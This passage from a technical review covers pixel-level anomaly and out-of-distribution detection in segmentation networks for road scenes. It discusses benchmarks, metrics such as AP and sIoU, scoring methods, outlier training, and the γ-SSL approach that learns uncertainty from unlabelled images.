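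Averaging several networks does not remove the uncertainty at edges. Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026), in *Energy-Aware NECO*, found that an ensemble's entropy was high along edges throughout the scene but only in parts of the unknown objects. A threshold low enough to flag the whole of an unknown object would also flag the outlines of familiar ones.

### Test images with unknown objects

To test an anomaly score, researchers need street images that contain objects missing from Cityscapes, each outlined by hand. Lost and Found has 1,203 test images, but they are mostly video frames from only 13 scenes and show nine types of object. It also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images, so later studies often exclude images of them.

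One part of *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) reuses Lost and Found images with better labels. Another part, Fishyscapes Static, consists of Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from an unrelated photo collection. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), it has 30 public images for validation and 1,000 hidden ones for testing. StreetHazards, which *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) used in a wider benchmark, comes from a driving simulator. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) reports that it has 12 training classes, 1,500 test images and 250 different unknown objects. Simulation and pasting make it easy to add variety, but a detector may react to an object's artificial look instead of its unfamiliarity.

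Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, therefore collected real photographs and kept the labels private. Their benchmark has two tracks:

- **RoadAnomaly21** has 100 images, each from a different scene, with 26 types of object that fit no Cityscapes class. The objects can be anywhere in the picture and are often large, such as an animal close to the camera.
- **RoadObstacle21** has 327 images with 31 types of object, all on the road ahead. Only the road area counts. Anything that blocks the way is an obstacle, whether or not its class is known.

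In the obstacle track, a patch of road that merely looks different from the rest counts as drivable. A detector that flagged the wet clay would therefore lose points, even if the delivery robot would sink into it.

### A small obstacle among two million pixels

Suppose a 2048 by 1024 image contains an obstacle of 900 pixels, about 30 by 30. A detector finds 95% of the obstacle's pixels and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags

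0.95 × 900 + 0.05 × 2,096,252 ≈ 855 + 104,813 ≈ 105,700 pixels,

and only 0.8% of them belong to the obstacle. For half of the flagged pixels to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.04%.

AUROC does not reveal the problem. If the scores of obstacle pixels and other pixels follow normal distributions of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of 0.99. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of anomalous pixels found, over all thresholds. In a results table in *OoDDINO* (2025), a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.968 on Fishyscapes Static but an AP of only 27%.

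Precision depends on how common the anomalies are, so AP figures from different test sets are not comparable. Anomalies make up about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% in RoadObstacle21. The detector in the example would have a precision of 76% on the first and about 5% on the second. FPR95, calculated here with anomalous pixels as the target class, does not depend on this proportion.

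Pixel counts also let large objects drown out small ones. If an image contains a cow of 90,000 pixels and a box of 900, a detector that finds the whole cow and misses the box has found 99% of the anomalous pixels. It has found only half of the objects. Chan, Lis and colleagues therefore also score connected regions. For a true region k, they compute

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K| / |(k ∪ K) \ A|,

where K is the union of all predicted regions that touch k, and A contains the pixels of other true anomalies. Leaving out A means that one prediction covering two neighbouring boxes is not penalized for joining them. A true region counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it lies on true anomalies. The two kinds of error enter the score

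F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of regions found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. The benchmark averages F1 over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

F1 now depends on how the false alarms are arranged. If the 104,813 wrong pixels in the example form a single shadow away from the obstacle, there is one false region and F1 is 0.67. If they are scattered in specks of 100 pixels, there are more than a thousand false regions and F1 is about 0.002. The robot could perhaps steer around the shadow, but the specks would leave it no clear path.

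To compute region scores, the benchmark by default uses the anomaly-score threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels. A robot on a new street has no such labels, so its builder must fix the threshold in advance and should expect worse results.

### What the softmax discards

The simplest anomaly scores use only the network's outputs at one pixel. In the formulas below, p are the class probabilities, z the logits, and a higher score is more suspicious:

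- Softmax score: 1 − max pₖ
- Entropy: −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ
- Maximum logit: −max zₖ
- Energy: −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The softmax score uses only the winning probability, while entropy also reflects how the rest is spread over the other classes. Neither can recover the overall level of the logits, because the softmax has already removed it. The logarithm of the confidence is

ln(max pₖ) = max zₖ − ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

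The overall level of the logits cancels between the two terms on the right. The maximum logit and the energy each use only one of these terms, so they preserve that level.

The table gives the logits and scores for three hypothetical pixels, where the classes are road, pavement and grass. Entropy is again scaled from 0 to 1.

| Pixel | Logits | Softmax score | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
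| Ordinary road | 6, 2, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −6 | −6.02 |
| Unknown object | 1, −3, −4.5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −1 | −1.02 |
| Edge of a kerb | 6, 5.9, 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | −6 | −6.65 |

The softmax score and entropy flag the harmless kerb but cannot distinguish the object from the road. The other two scores flag the object. These two work when unfamiliar things produce weak logits for every class, which fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. If the object had the same logits as the road, all four scores would miss it.

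*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* reports that the maximum logit greatly outperformed softmax confidence at finding anomalies in driving scenes. However, low logits do not reliably indicate a whole object. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), a refinement that standardizes the maximum logit still had an F1 below 15% on RoadAnomaly21 and below 12% on RoadObstacle21.

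### Rejection by all masks

Networks such as Mask2Former, which build their labels from masks, allow another kind of score. If mask i covers a pixel with strength mᵢ and has probability pᵢ(k) for class k, the pixel's total for that class is

Lₖ = Σᵢ mᵢ · pᵢ(k).

The RbA ("rejected by all") method treats a pixel as anomalous when these totals are low for every known class. Its score is −Σₖ g(Lₖ), where g is a function, such as tanh, that limits how much any one class can contribute.

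Suppose the totals for road, car and person are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01 at a road pixel and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 at a pixel of a crate. The scores are −0.77 and −0.10, so the crate pixel is much more suspicious. Dividing its totals by their sum would give road a probability of 0.6 and hide that no mask covers the crate. Since a mask usually spans a whole object or surface, the score also tends to be more even inside an object and less sensitive to edges. The method fails if the road mask extends over the crate, or if a mask for cars covers an unknown vehicle.

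### Distance in feature space

Scores computed from logits miss any information that the last layer discards. That layer is usually a linear map. If it turns 256 features into 19 logits, the features can change in at least 237 independent directions without affecting any logit. An unknown object's features may differ from the road's only in those directions, and the object would then get the same score as the road.

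A detector can measure such differences directly. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from a pixel's features h to the nearest class mean μₖ,

minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

where the covariance matrix Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where familiar features vary a lot. Other methods use the distance to the nearest stored training features, or train a second model to estimate how densely familiar features fill the space around h.

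All of them depend on having features that still distinguish the object. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of density model on two sets of features from networks of the same design. The AP, averaged over three validation sets, was 52% with features learned by classifying ImageNet photographs and 69% with features from DINOv3, which learned from images without labels. Feature collapse in the classifier may explain the gap.

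Distance from the training data also does not distinguish unknown objects from known ones in new surroundings. In tests by Chan, Lis and colleagues, a density model fitted to Cityscapes features had an AP of 62% on Lost and Found, whose streets resemble those of Cityscapes, but only 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which includes snow, dirty roads and many kinds of surface. Softmax confidence had an AP of 16% on RoadObstacle21. They attribute the density model's failure to the change of surroundings, since an unusual road surface is also far from the training data.

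### Training with outlier images

Instead of hoping that unknown objects will produce unusual outputs, engineers can train the network to be uncertain about things outside its classes. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk mixed photographs of such things into the training data and used the loss

L = (1 − λ) · E_in[−ln p_y] + λ · E_out[−(1/q) Σₖ ln pₖ].

The first average is the ordinary cross-entropy over Cityscapes pixels, where y is the true class. The second average is over outlier pixels, where q is the number of classes. λ sets the balance between the two. The outlier term is lowest when the network assigns every class a probability of 1/q, which is also when entropy is highest.

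The derivative of the outlier term with respect to logit zₖ is pₖ − 1/q. If the clay pixel from the three-class example appeared as an outlier, with a probability of 0.978 for road, the derivative for road would be +0.645. Training would then lower the road logit strongly, whereas cross-entropy with the label "road" raised it slightly.

The outliers came from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers removed pictures containing anything from the Cityscapes classes, which left 46,751. In each of four passes, they mixed 297 random pictures from this pool with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, with λ set to 0.9. The network could already segment streets, so the retraining was short.

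| Test set and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, AP | 46% | 76% |
| Lost and Found, FPR95 | 35% | 9% |
| Fishyscapes validation images, AP | 28% | 81% |
| Fishyscapes validation images, FPR95 | 18% | 5% |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 90% | 89% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. Cityscapes itself contains objects outside the 19 classes, in regions that annotators marked as void. When the researchers used these as outliers instead of COCO, the network got better at detecting void objects in other Cityscapes images. But on Lost and Found its AP fell from 46% to 17%, because its entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. The researchers concluded that the void objects were not varied enough and too specific to one dataset.

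COCO works better because it is so varied, but this also means that supposedly unknown objects can resemble ones in the training data. The retrained network was not trained on any images from the test sets, but it was trained on images of cats, and some of the test obstacles are dogs. The gain may be smaller for something that resembles nothing in COCO, such as a piece of machinery fallen from a lorry. The results also depend on the network. A weaker one gained 15 points of AP on Lost and Found but lost 4 points of mIoU.

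High entropy still produced many false alarms. With a low threshold of 0.3, the retrained network missed 191 obstacles in Lost and Found and flagged 8,068 false regions. A logistic regression then filtered the flagged regions using 83 measurements of each, including its size, its shape and the mean and variance of its entropy. This cut the false regions to 290 but raised the number of missed obstacles to 308. The original network, at its best threshold and without the filter, flagged 158 false regions and missed 1,084 obstacles.

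These counts somewhat overstate performance, because an obstacle counted as found if even one pixel overlapped, and the regression was trained on other regions of the same test set. Even so, a filter applied to whole regions can remove false alarms that no pixel threshold could, since it can use shape to distinguish a thin strip along a kerb from a crate.

Later methods often place the outliers in street scenes. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cuts objects out of COCO images, resizes them and pastes them at random places in Cityscapes images. The resulting image might show a giraffe surrounded by familiar road, which is closer to what a robot would meet than a separate photograph of a giraffe.

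### Detectors without outlier images

Several recent methods avoid outlier images and so do not depend on anyone's choice of them. Energy-Aware NECO, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, combines two of the scores above in a single pass through one network. It finds the main directions in which familiar features vary and computes how much of a pixel's deviation from the mean feature μ lies along them,

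r = ‖P(h − μ)‖ / ‖h − μ‖,

where P projects onto those directions. If a deviation has a length of 5 and its projection a length of 4.9, r is 0.98 and the pixel looks familiar. A projection of length 3 gives 0.6. An unknown object whose features stay within the main directions would pass this test, but its weak logits might still give it away. The method therefore puts r and the energy on a common scale, using familiar images only, and adds them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

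On a small version of MUAD, a driving dataset with labelled unknown objects, the combination had an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the feature ratio alone, 0.817 for the energy alone and 0.812 for the entropy of an ensemble. But the ensemble raised fewer false alarms when the threshold had to catch 98% of the unknown pixels, a setting that a cautious builder may want. Zhang and colleagues do not report precision. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with the combination's AUROC would flag more than half of familiar pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

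Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty*, changed the training loss of an evidential network, which outputs evidence for each class and reports high uncertainty when the total is small. They argue that the usual squared-error loss pushes predictions towards one-hot distributions, which put all the probability on one class. Their replacement is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If every pair of classes is one unit apart, the distance between the prediction and a one-hot label is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class.

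The new loss alone raised the AP on Lost and Found from 26% to 48%, about the same as the entropy of an ordinary softmax network (47%). Adding a little of the old loss helped further, but the right weight for it was hard to find. The AP on RoadObstacle21 fell from 31% at a weight of 0.40 to 20% at 0.45 and 12% at 0.50. The researchers chose later settings by their results on Lost and Found, and the combination that did best there had an AP of only 3% on RoadObstacle21. A robot builder can't tune these weights for a new city without labelled unknown objects from that city, which they don't have.

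Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, did no training at all. They ask SAM 2 to outline the road and treat whatever it leaves out as a possible obstacle:

1. Three points near the bottom of the image tell SAM 2 what to include, two points near the top tell it what to exclude, and a box limits it to the lower 70% of the picture.
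2. SAM 2 returns a logit ℓ for each pixel. The anomaly score is 1 − σ(ℓ), where σ is the sigmoid function, so it is high where the model is sure that a pixel is not road.
3. Pixels with a score above 0.5 form candidate regions. Simple rules remove tiny specks and the bonnet of the car.
4. A second pretrained model estimates depth from the same image. The method drops a region if its median depth is almost the same as that of the road just around it, as it would be for a manhole cover or a painted line.

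Prompting with the box raised the AP on Lost and Found from 24% to 71%. The effect of removing specks shows again why region scores are needed. On a set of video sequences with road obstacles, the pixel-level AP was 93%, but F1 was only 3%. Dropping regions of fewer than 200 pixels raised F1 to 23%, and the depth check then raised it to 34%.

The method's assumptions also limit it. The points that mark the road suit a forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the robot could lie under one of them. Varghese and colleagues accept that the depth check may discard flat anomalies, which they consider less dangerous than objects that stick up. This may hold for a car that meets a flattened box, but it is less likely to hold for a small robot that meets wet clay.

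### Leading results

The table compares these methods on the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Each entry gives AP and then FPR95, both in percent. UNO (2024) combines the network's uncertainty with a learned score for an extra class of negative examples.

| Method | Road obstacles | Anomalies anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.7 / 16.6 | 28.0 / 72.0 |
| Wasserstein loss (old-loss weight 0.40) | 30.7 / 42.3 | 54.3 / 50.4 |
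| SAM 2 and depth | 51.3 / 3.8 | 14.6 / 69.7 |
| Entropy training with COCO | 85.1 / 0.8 | 85.5 / 15.0 |
| RbA | 95.1 / 0.1 | 94.5 / 4.6 |
| UNO | 93.2 / 0.2 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
| SAFe | 95.5 / 0.04 | 95.9 / 4.1 |

SAM 2 with depth is worse than softmax confidence at detecting anomalies across the whole image, which is expected because it searches only the road. RbA and UNO both train with synthetic outliers, so the table does not show how much of their lead comes from the scores themselves.

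SAFe reaches similar results without outliers. It estimates the density of a pixel's DINOv3 features for each known class y and adds these up,

p(h) = Σ_y p(h | y) · P(y),

where P(y) is the share of class y in the training data. A low total marks the pixel as suspicious. SAM 3, the successor of SAM 2, then divides the image into segments, and the method averages the scores within each one. Finally, it asks SAM 3 for everything that matches "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky" and gives those pixels the lowest score in the image.

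The last step removes many false alarms, but an obstacle that SAM 3 includes in the road also gets the lowest score. This may partly explain why the SAM 3 steps raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11% on the Lost and Found images of Fishyscapes, even though they also raised AP from 60% to 81%. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, which is too slow to warn a moving car, but it could check recorded drives.

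A detector with almost perfect pixel scores may still fail to separate individual objects, an ability that *OoDIS* (2024) considers necessary for tracking and navigation. On that benchmark's version of the road-obstacle images, where a method must outline each object separately, SAFe had the best AP, 42%.

Delić and colleagues also tested Cityscapes-trained methods on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. On its video frames with anomalies anywhere in the scene, UNO's AP was 37% and its FPR95 92%, compared with 96% and 2% on SegmentMeIfYouCan. UNO's FPR95 was still 90% after training on ISSU's own images, so the new streets explain only part of the decline. SAFe had a lower FPR95, 20%, but its AP was only 29%. On video frames with road obstacles, SAFe had an AP of 86% and an FPR95 of 5%, while RbA fell to 38% and 88%. A builder who chose RbA for its 0.1% false-alarm rate on SegmentMeIfYouCan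 could find that it flags most of the road in another city.

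## Learning to recognise unfamiliar scenes from unlabelled images

Detectors that work well on one set of streets can fail in another city, and nobody can label every scene a robot might encounter. Unlabelled images are much easier to get, because a robot can collect them by driving around with a camera. David Williams and colleagues at the Oxford Robotics Institute developed three ways to use such images to train a segmentation network whose uncertainty is high where its predicted labels are wrong.

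In the thesis that collects this work, Williams argues that distribution shift affects how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, not only its overall level, so adjusting the temperature can't repair it. Williams infers this partly from studies by Ovadia and colleagues and Minderer and colleagues, but those studies measured calibration, which can be poor even when the ranking is intact. Williams's own measurements are better evidence. For an ordinary network trained on Cityscapes, the AUROC for separating correct from wrong pixels was 0.82 on Cityscapes, 0.72 in London, 0.69 in the New Forest and 0.67 in the Scottish Highlands. The ranking clearly got worse but stayed above chance.

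### The SAX test images

The figures for the three British places come from SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain), a dataset that the Oxford group built for this purpose. It has more than 700 labelled images, all reserved for testing, and about 100,000 unlabelled images from each place. The group sampled the unlabelled images from video four times a second and removed only those taken too close in time or location to a test image.

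The labels follow the Cityscapes class list, but the classes often look different from those in Cityscapes. Roads in the Highlands are often gravel or dirt tracks, and the "terrain" class covers heather moorland instead of grass. Williams deliberately chose images with objects outside the list, such as horses, and counted any label on them as an error. A network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 57% of pixels correctly in London, 54% in the New Forest and 39% in the Highlands.

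The tests measure AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision here is the share of accepted pixels that are labelled correctly, and recall is the share of correctly labelled pixels that the system accepts. Only AUROC is independent of the network's accuracy, although Williams describes both areas that way. A random ranking has an AUPR equal to the accuracy, so a network can raise its AUPR just by labelling more pixels correctly.

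### Separating driving images from other photographs

Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021), in *Fool Me Once*, used labelled driving images and ImageNet photographs without their labels. The ImageNet photographs represent everything that is not a street scene. The method moves the features of outliers away from those of street scenes, whereas the entropy training in the previous section flattened the class probabilities on outliers.

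1. Paste pieces of ImageNet photographs into driving images, and the reverse. Also paste pieces between images of the same collection, so that a pasted edge does not give away an outlier. Blur the edges and match the colours to the background.
2. Train the encoder with the usual segmentation loss and a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of driving pixels together and pushes ImageNet features away from them.
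3. Freeze the encoder and train a second decoder to output an OOD score for every pixel.

For a driving pixel a, the contrastive loss is

Lₐ = −Σ_b ln [ exp(zₐ·z_b/τ) / Σ_c m_c exp(zₐ·z_c/τ) ],

where z is a feature vector, b runs over the other driving pixels, c runs over all other pixels of both kinds, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is only one other driving pixel, with a similarity zₐ·z_b of 0.8, and one ImageNet pixel. The loss is 0.127 if the ImageNet pixel's similarity is 0.6 and 0.002 if it is 0.2.

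ImageNet also contains cars and buildings, and a photograph of a hummingbird may consist mostly of leaves. The factor m_c therefore drops the 20% of ImageNet features most similar to driving features. The loss does not pull the remaining ImageNet features towards one another, since they have little in common.

The ImageNet terms also prevent feature collapse. If all features became identical, driving pixels would be as similar to ImageNet pixels as to one another, and the loss would stay high. The loss acts on a projection of the features, so the features used for segmentation can still differ between road and car.

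In a test with objects pasted into street images, the best overlap between detected and true regions was 0.51, compared with 0.16 for softmax confidence. Williams and colleagues also tested 1,000 images from WildDash, a collection of dashcam pictures from around the world. After rejecting 40% of pixels, their network reached an mIoU that the other methods reached only by rejecting 70% to 80%. They chose the images that the softmax baseline segmented worst, which biases the comparison against that baseline. Many of the other loss functions that beat softmax confidence on pasted objects did no better than softmax confidence on these real scenes.

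Williams later retested a version of the method on SAX, using softmax confidence as the score instead of a second decoder. AUROC rose to 0.758 in London, 0.782 in the New Forest and 0.738 in the Highlands. But flattening the class probabilities on the same mixed images gave 0.777, 0.765 and 0.760, so the contrastive loss added little on SAX. Its advantage was clearer on WildDash, where it reached 0.799 against 0.751. On Cityscapes, the contrastive method lowered AUROC from 0.824 to 0.745.

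The blending mattered more: without matched colours and blurred edges, the contrastive network's AUPR on WildDash fell from 0.862 to 0.680. Training seems to work better when the outliers are hard to distinguish from street scenes, and real driving images from an unfamiliar place are even harder to distinguish.

### Agreement between two views

Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, therefore replaced ImageNet with unlabelled driving images from the new place. An image from the Highlands may show familiar sky and road next to an unfamiliar loch. Nobody has marked which pixels the network gets wrong, so their method, γ-SSL, trains the network using whether it gives the same labels to two altered views of the image.

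The network represents each class by a prototype, the average feature of that class in the labelled Cityscapes images, scaled to length 1. The score of a pixel for class k is the similarity between its feature z and the prototype pₖ,

sₖ = z·pₖ.

The network assigns each pixel the class with the highest score and accepts the label only if that score exceeds a threshold γ. Suppose the clay pixel scores 0.62 for road, 0.35 for pavement and 0.20 for grass. With the paper's temperature of 0.07, a softmax over these scores gives road a confidence of 0.98. But a threshold of 0.70 on the scores themselves rejects the pixel, because it isn't close enough to any class.

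Each training round on the unlabelled images has four steps:

1. Make two views of an image, one of which enlarges a smaller part of the other, and change their colours differently.
2. Segment both views, line up the results and mark the pixels where the classes agree.
3. Set γ so that the share of accepted pixels equals the share that agree. If 700 of 1,000 pixels agree, accept the 700 with the highest scores.
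4. Update the encoder so that the two views give more similar class probabilities, but only on the accepted pixels.

The loss in the last step is

L_c = Σᵢ Mᵢ · H(p′ᵢ, pᵢ) / Σᵢ Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ is 1 for an accepted pixel and 0 otherwise, and H is the cross-entropy between the two views' class probabilities. The 700 accepted pixels need not be the 700 that agree. But the loss pulls accepted pixels towards their prototypes and leaves the others where they are, which widens the gap between the two groups. Training on labelled Cityscapes images continues alongside. In use, the robot needs one pass through the network, which gives each pixel either a class or the mark "uncertain".

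### Keeping the features from collapsing

Two views of an image agree perfectly if the network labels everything as road. When Williams and colleagues trained the network on the new images with L_c alone, their features tended to collapse onto a few prototypes, regardless of what the images showed.

They added two losses that spread the features out. One penalizes each pair of features zᵢ and zⱼ by exp(−2‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²), which is 1 for identical features and 0.0003 for opposite ones. The other pushes the class prototypes apart. They also segmented one view with an ordinary segmentation head and the other with the prototypes. L_c updates neither the head nor the prototypes, so they cannot adapt to a collapsed encoder.

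When both views had the same kind of output, nearly every network collapsed onto a single prototype, usually road. Some of the scores still looked good. In the Highlands, one collapsed network correctly sorted 90% of pixels into "correct and accepted" or "wrong and rejected", but it did so by rejecting nearly every pixel, and the share it both accepted and labelled correctly was zero.

### Results on SAX

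The table gives AUROC and then AUPR for networks whose only labelled images came from Cityscapes. The last row shows a version that trained on London images before training on images from the test location.

| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.723 / 0.711 | 0.686 / 0.631 | 0.674 / 0.525 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.630 / 0.714 | 0.645 / 0.733 | 0.629 / 0.663 |
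| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.755 / 0.878 | 0.774 / 0.889 | 0.725 / 0.744 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 / 0.949 | 0.880 / 0.921 | 0.776 / 0.726 |
| γ-SSL, London first | – | 0.880 / 0.942 | 0.859 / 0.887 |

The paper's headline results for the Highlands are relative gains of 10.7% in AUROC and 19.2% in AUPR. The 10.7% is the gain from adding the London stage to γ-SSL, which raised AUROC from 0.776 to 0.859. The gain over the best outside method, a variant of dropout with an AUROC of 0.735, is 17%. The 19.2% is the gain in AUPR over dropout (0.887 against 0.744). Some of it may come from better segmentation, since the London stage also made the network more accurate.

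Without the London stage, γ-SSL had a slightly lower AUPR in the Highlands than dropout, even though it trained on 100,000 unlabelled images from the area. A network that mislabels most of the Highlands gets a poor training signal from the agreement between its own predictions. Training on London images first gives it a better starting point but requires collecting images in both places.

Even the better version makes many mistakes. At the threshold that sorted the most Highland pixels correctly, it accepted and correctly labelled 43% of all pixels, rejected another 35% that it had mislabelled, and misjudged the remaining 22%. Dropout accepted and correctly labelled 23%.

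γ-SSL is also fast. On a data-centre graphics card it processed 183 images per second, compared with 159 for an ordinary network, 27 for the ensemble of five and 20 for dropout. On a laptop processor it managed only 1.5, so a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel a metre between images.

γ-SSL's advantage shrank when the labelled images were more varied. Williams and colleagues repeated the tests with labels from Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), an American dataset that includes night, rain and snow. In the Highlands, the AUROC of an ensemble of ten rose from 0.608 to 0.866, slightly above the 0.855 of γ-SSL with the London stage. In London, γ-SSL still led clearly, at 0.889 against 0.834 for the best alternative. A builder who has varied labels and enough computing power for an ensemble may therefore gain little from γ-SSL in some places.

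### What each part contributes

The group removed parts of γ-SSL one at a time and measured AUROC again.

| Version | London | New Forest | Highlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| Prototypes only, no unlabelled images | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Cityscapes in place of the new images | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Agreement enforced on all pixels | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
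| Dropout in place of altered views | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.705 |
| No losses to spread the features | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.720 |

Distance to a prototype is a better score than softmax confidence, even without unlabelled images. The rest of the gain requires both images from the new place and a loss that skips uncertain pixels. If the loss enforces agreement on every pixel, training also pulls pixels that the network can't recognise towards a known class.

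Using a separate threshold for each class lowered the best F0.5 score in London from 0.893 to 0.772. F0.5 combines precision and recall, giving more weight to precision.

### When both views are wrong

The method assumes that a label is probably right if it stays the same when the crop and colour change. This assumption can fail for a strip of wet clay. The clay is flat, smooth and in front of the robot in both views, so the network may label it as road both times. If its score also exceeds γ, the loss pulls the clay closer to the road prototype and makes the error harder to detect.

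Shared errors also distort the threshold. If the views agree on 75% of pixels but the network classifies only 60% correctly, the method still accepts 75%, so at least a fifth of the accepted pixels must be misclassified.

Williams and colleagues do not measure how often the views agree on an error. Their best evidence is indirect, since training on agreement raised AUROC in all three places, which would be unlikely if agreement were a poor indicator of correctness. They also show examples in which the network mislabels an unknown object but marks it as uncertain, such as a horse on the road and a pile of timber labelled as a vehicle. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate.

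*UniMatchV2* also trains on unlabelled images by encouraging consistent labels across altered copies, but its purpose is to improve accuracy. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a bus that both UniMatchV2 and an ordinary network mislabelled. The ordinary network was highly uncertain about the bus, while UniMatchV2 was not. This example shows that consistency training can hide an error, but not that it usually does. Over whole test sets, the quality of UniMatchV2's uncertainty estimates hardly changed in artificial fog and improved in artificial rain.

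### New places and old thresholds

A network trained with γ-SSL on Highland images also worked beyond Scotland, with an AUROC of 0.852 on WildDash, compared with 0.803 for the best baseline, an ensemble. Unlabelled images from one unfamiliar place can therefore help in others. Williams and colleagues conclude from the higher scores on SAX that images from the place of deployment work best. But WildDash may be harder, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the place.

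The threshold γ computed during training worked almost as well as one fitted on 20 labelled images from the test place. The threshold with the best F0.5 in one SAX domain scored within 0.2% of the best achievable F0.5 in each of the other two.

But a threshold can transfer well in this sense even when errors increase. The network trained on London images had a best F0.5 of 0.893 in London and 0.785 in the Highlands. The London threshold came close to both figures, but the robot's labels would still be much less reliable in the Highlands. All three domains also share a camera setup and a country, so the test provides little evidence about a robot with a different camera.

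### Masked images and foundation-model features

Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Gamma-SSL*, simplified the method by starting from DINOv2, the foundation model that learned general image features without labels. It uses two networks:

1. Train the first network on labelled Cityscapes images, starting from DINOv2, and then freeze it.
2. Start a second network from the original DINOv2 encoder, with a new decoder.
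3. Show the first network a complete unlabelled image. Show the second network the same image twice, once complete and once with about half of its small square patches removed at random.
4. Compare the first network's labels with the second network's labels for the masked image. Set the confidence threshold so that the share of confident pixels equals the share that agree.
5. Train the second network to match the first on the masked image, but only at pixels where it is confident on the complete image. Continue training it on labelled Cityscapes images as well.

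The visible half of the image usually contains enough information to label the hidden half when the street is familiar, but often doesn't when it is unfamiliar, and the labels then diverge. The choice of patches to hide matters because a distant traffic light covers few of them. Hiding all of those patches would leave no trace of the light, while hiding only tiny areas would let the network fill the gaps from their neighbours. Removing patches independently at random usually avoids both problems.

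The output is again the maximum softmax probability. It ranked errors poorly after ordinary training but ranks them better here, because this training ties it to agreement.

Freezing the first network prevents feature collapse, because training the second to agree with it cannot push both towards a constant output. It does not correct errors that the first network makes consistently. The group tested freezing in an earlier variant that used crops instead of masks. In the New Forest, freezing raised AUPR from 0.932 to 0.975 with DINOv2 features, but results were mixed with features from the older DINO model.

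Masking was also less sensitive to its settings than the crop method. In the New Forest, its best F0.5 was 0.945 with 25% of patches removed and 0.951 with 75% removed. Two settings of the crop method gave 0.926 and 0.891.

The table gives AUPR for networks that all started from DINOv2.

| Method | London | New Forest | Highlands | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, encoder retrained | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
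| Softmax, encoder frozen | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Masked γ-SSL, BDD images | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| Masked γ-SSL, images from the test place | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.960 | – |

Masked γ-SSL came first everywhere, but its margins are much smaller than those of the original γ-SSL. In the Highlands, just freezing the DINOv2 encoder during training on Cityscapes raised AUPR from 0.861 to 0.931, and the masked training added another 0.029. Retraining the encoder on European streets apparently destroys some general features that help detect errors elsewhere, and freezing it keeps many of them with no extra effort.

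Foundation-model features also reduce the need for images from the place of deployment. Masked γ-SSL scored 0.952 in the Highlands when trained on unlabelled American images from BDD, almost as high as the 0.960 it scored when trained on Highland images. Williams and colleagues made these comparisons using AUPR and F0.5, which also increase with accuracy, so it is uncertain how much ranking alone improved.

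### Other approaches since 2024

All the SAX results come from the group that designed the methods and labelled the test images, so tests by other groups would be very useful. Later work has mostly pursued the same goal with different methods.

Zhou and colleagues' method for SAM2 needs no images from the place of deployment because it alters the colours and shapes in its training images instead. This suits a company that can't visit every place in advance, but 100,000 frames from the Highlands contain the area's real lochs, tracks and livestock, which altered training images may lack.

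In *DA-Cal*, Li and colleagues use unlabelled images from the new place to correct the network's confidence. They warn that fitting a separate temperature for every pixel on such images can overfit to accidental features of the new surroundings. γ-SSL has a similar risk because it also learns from the network's own unchecked labels.

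## From uncertain pixels to a safe robot action

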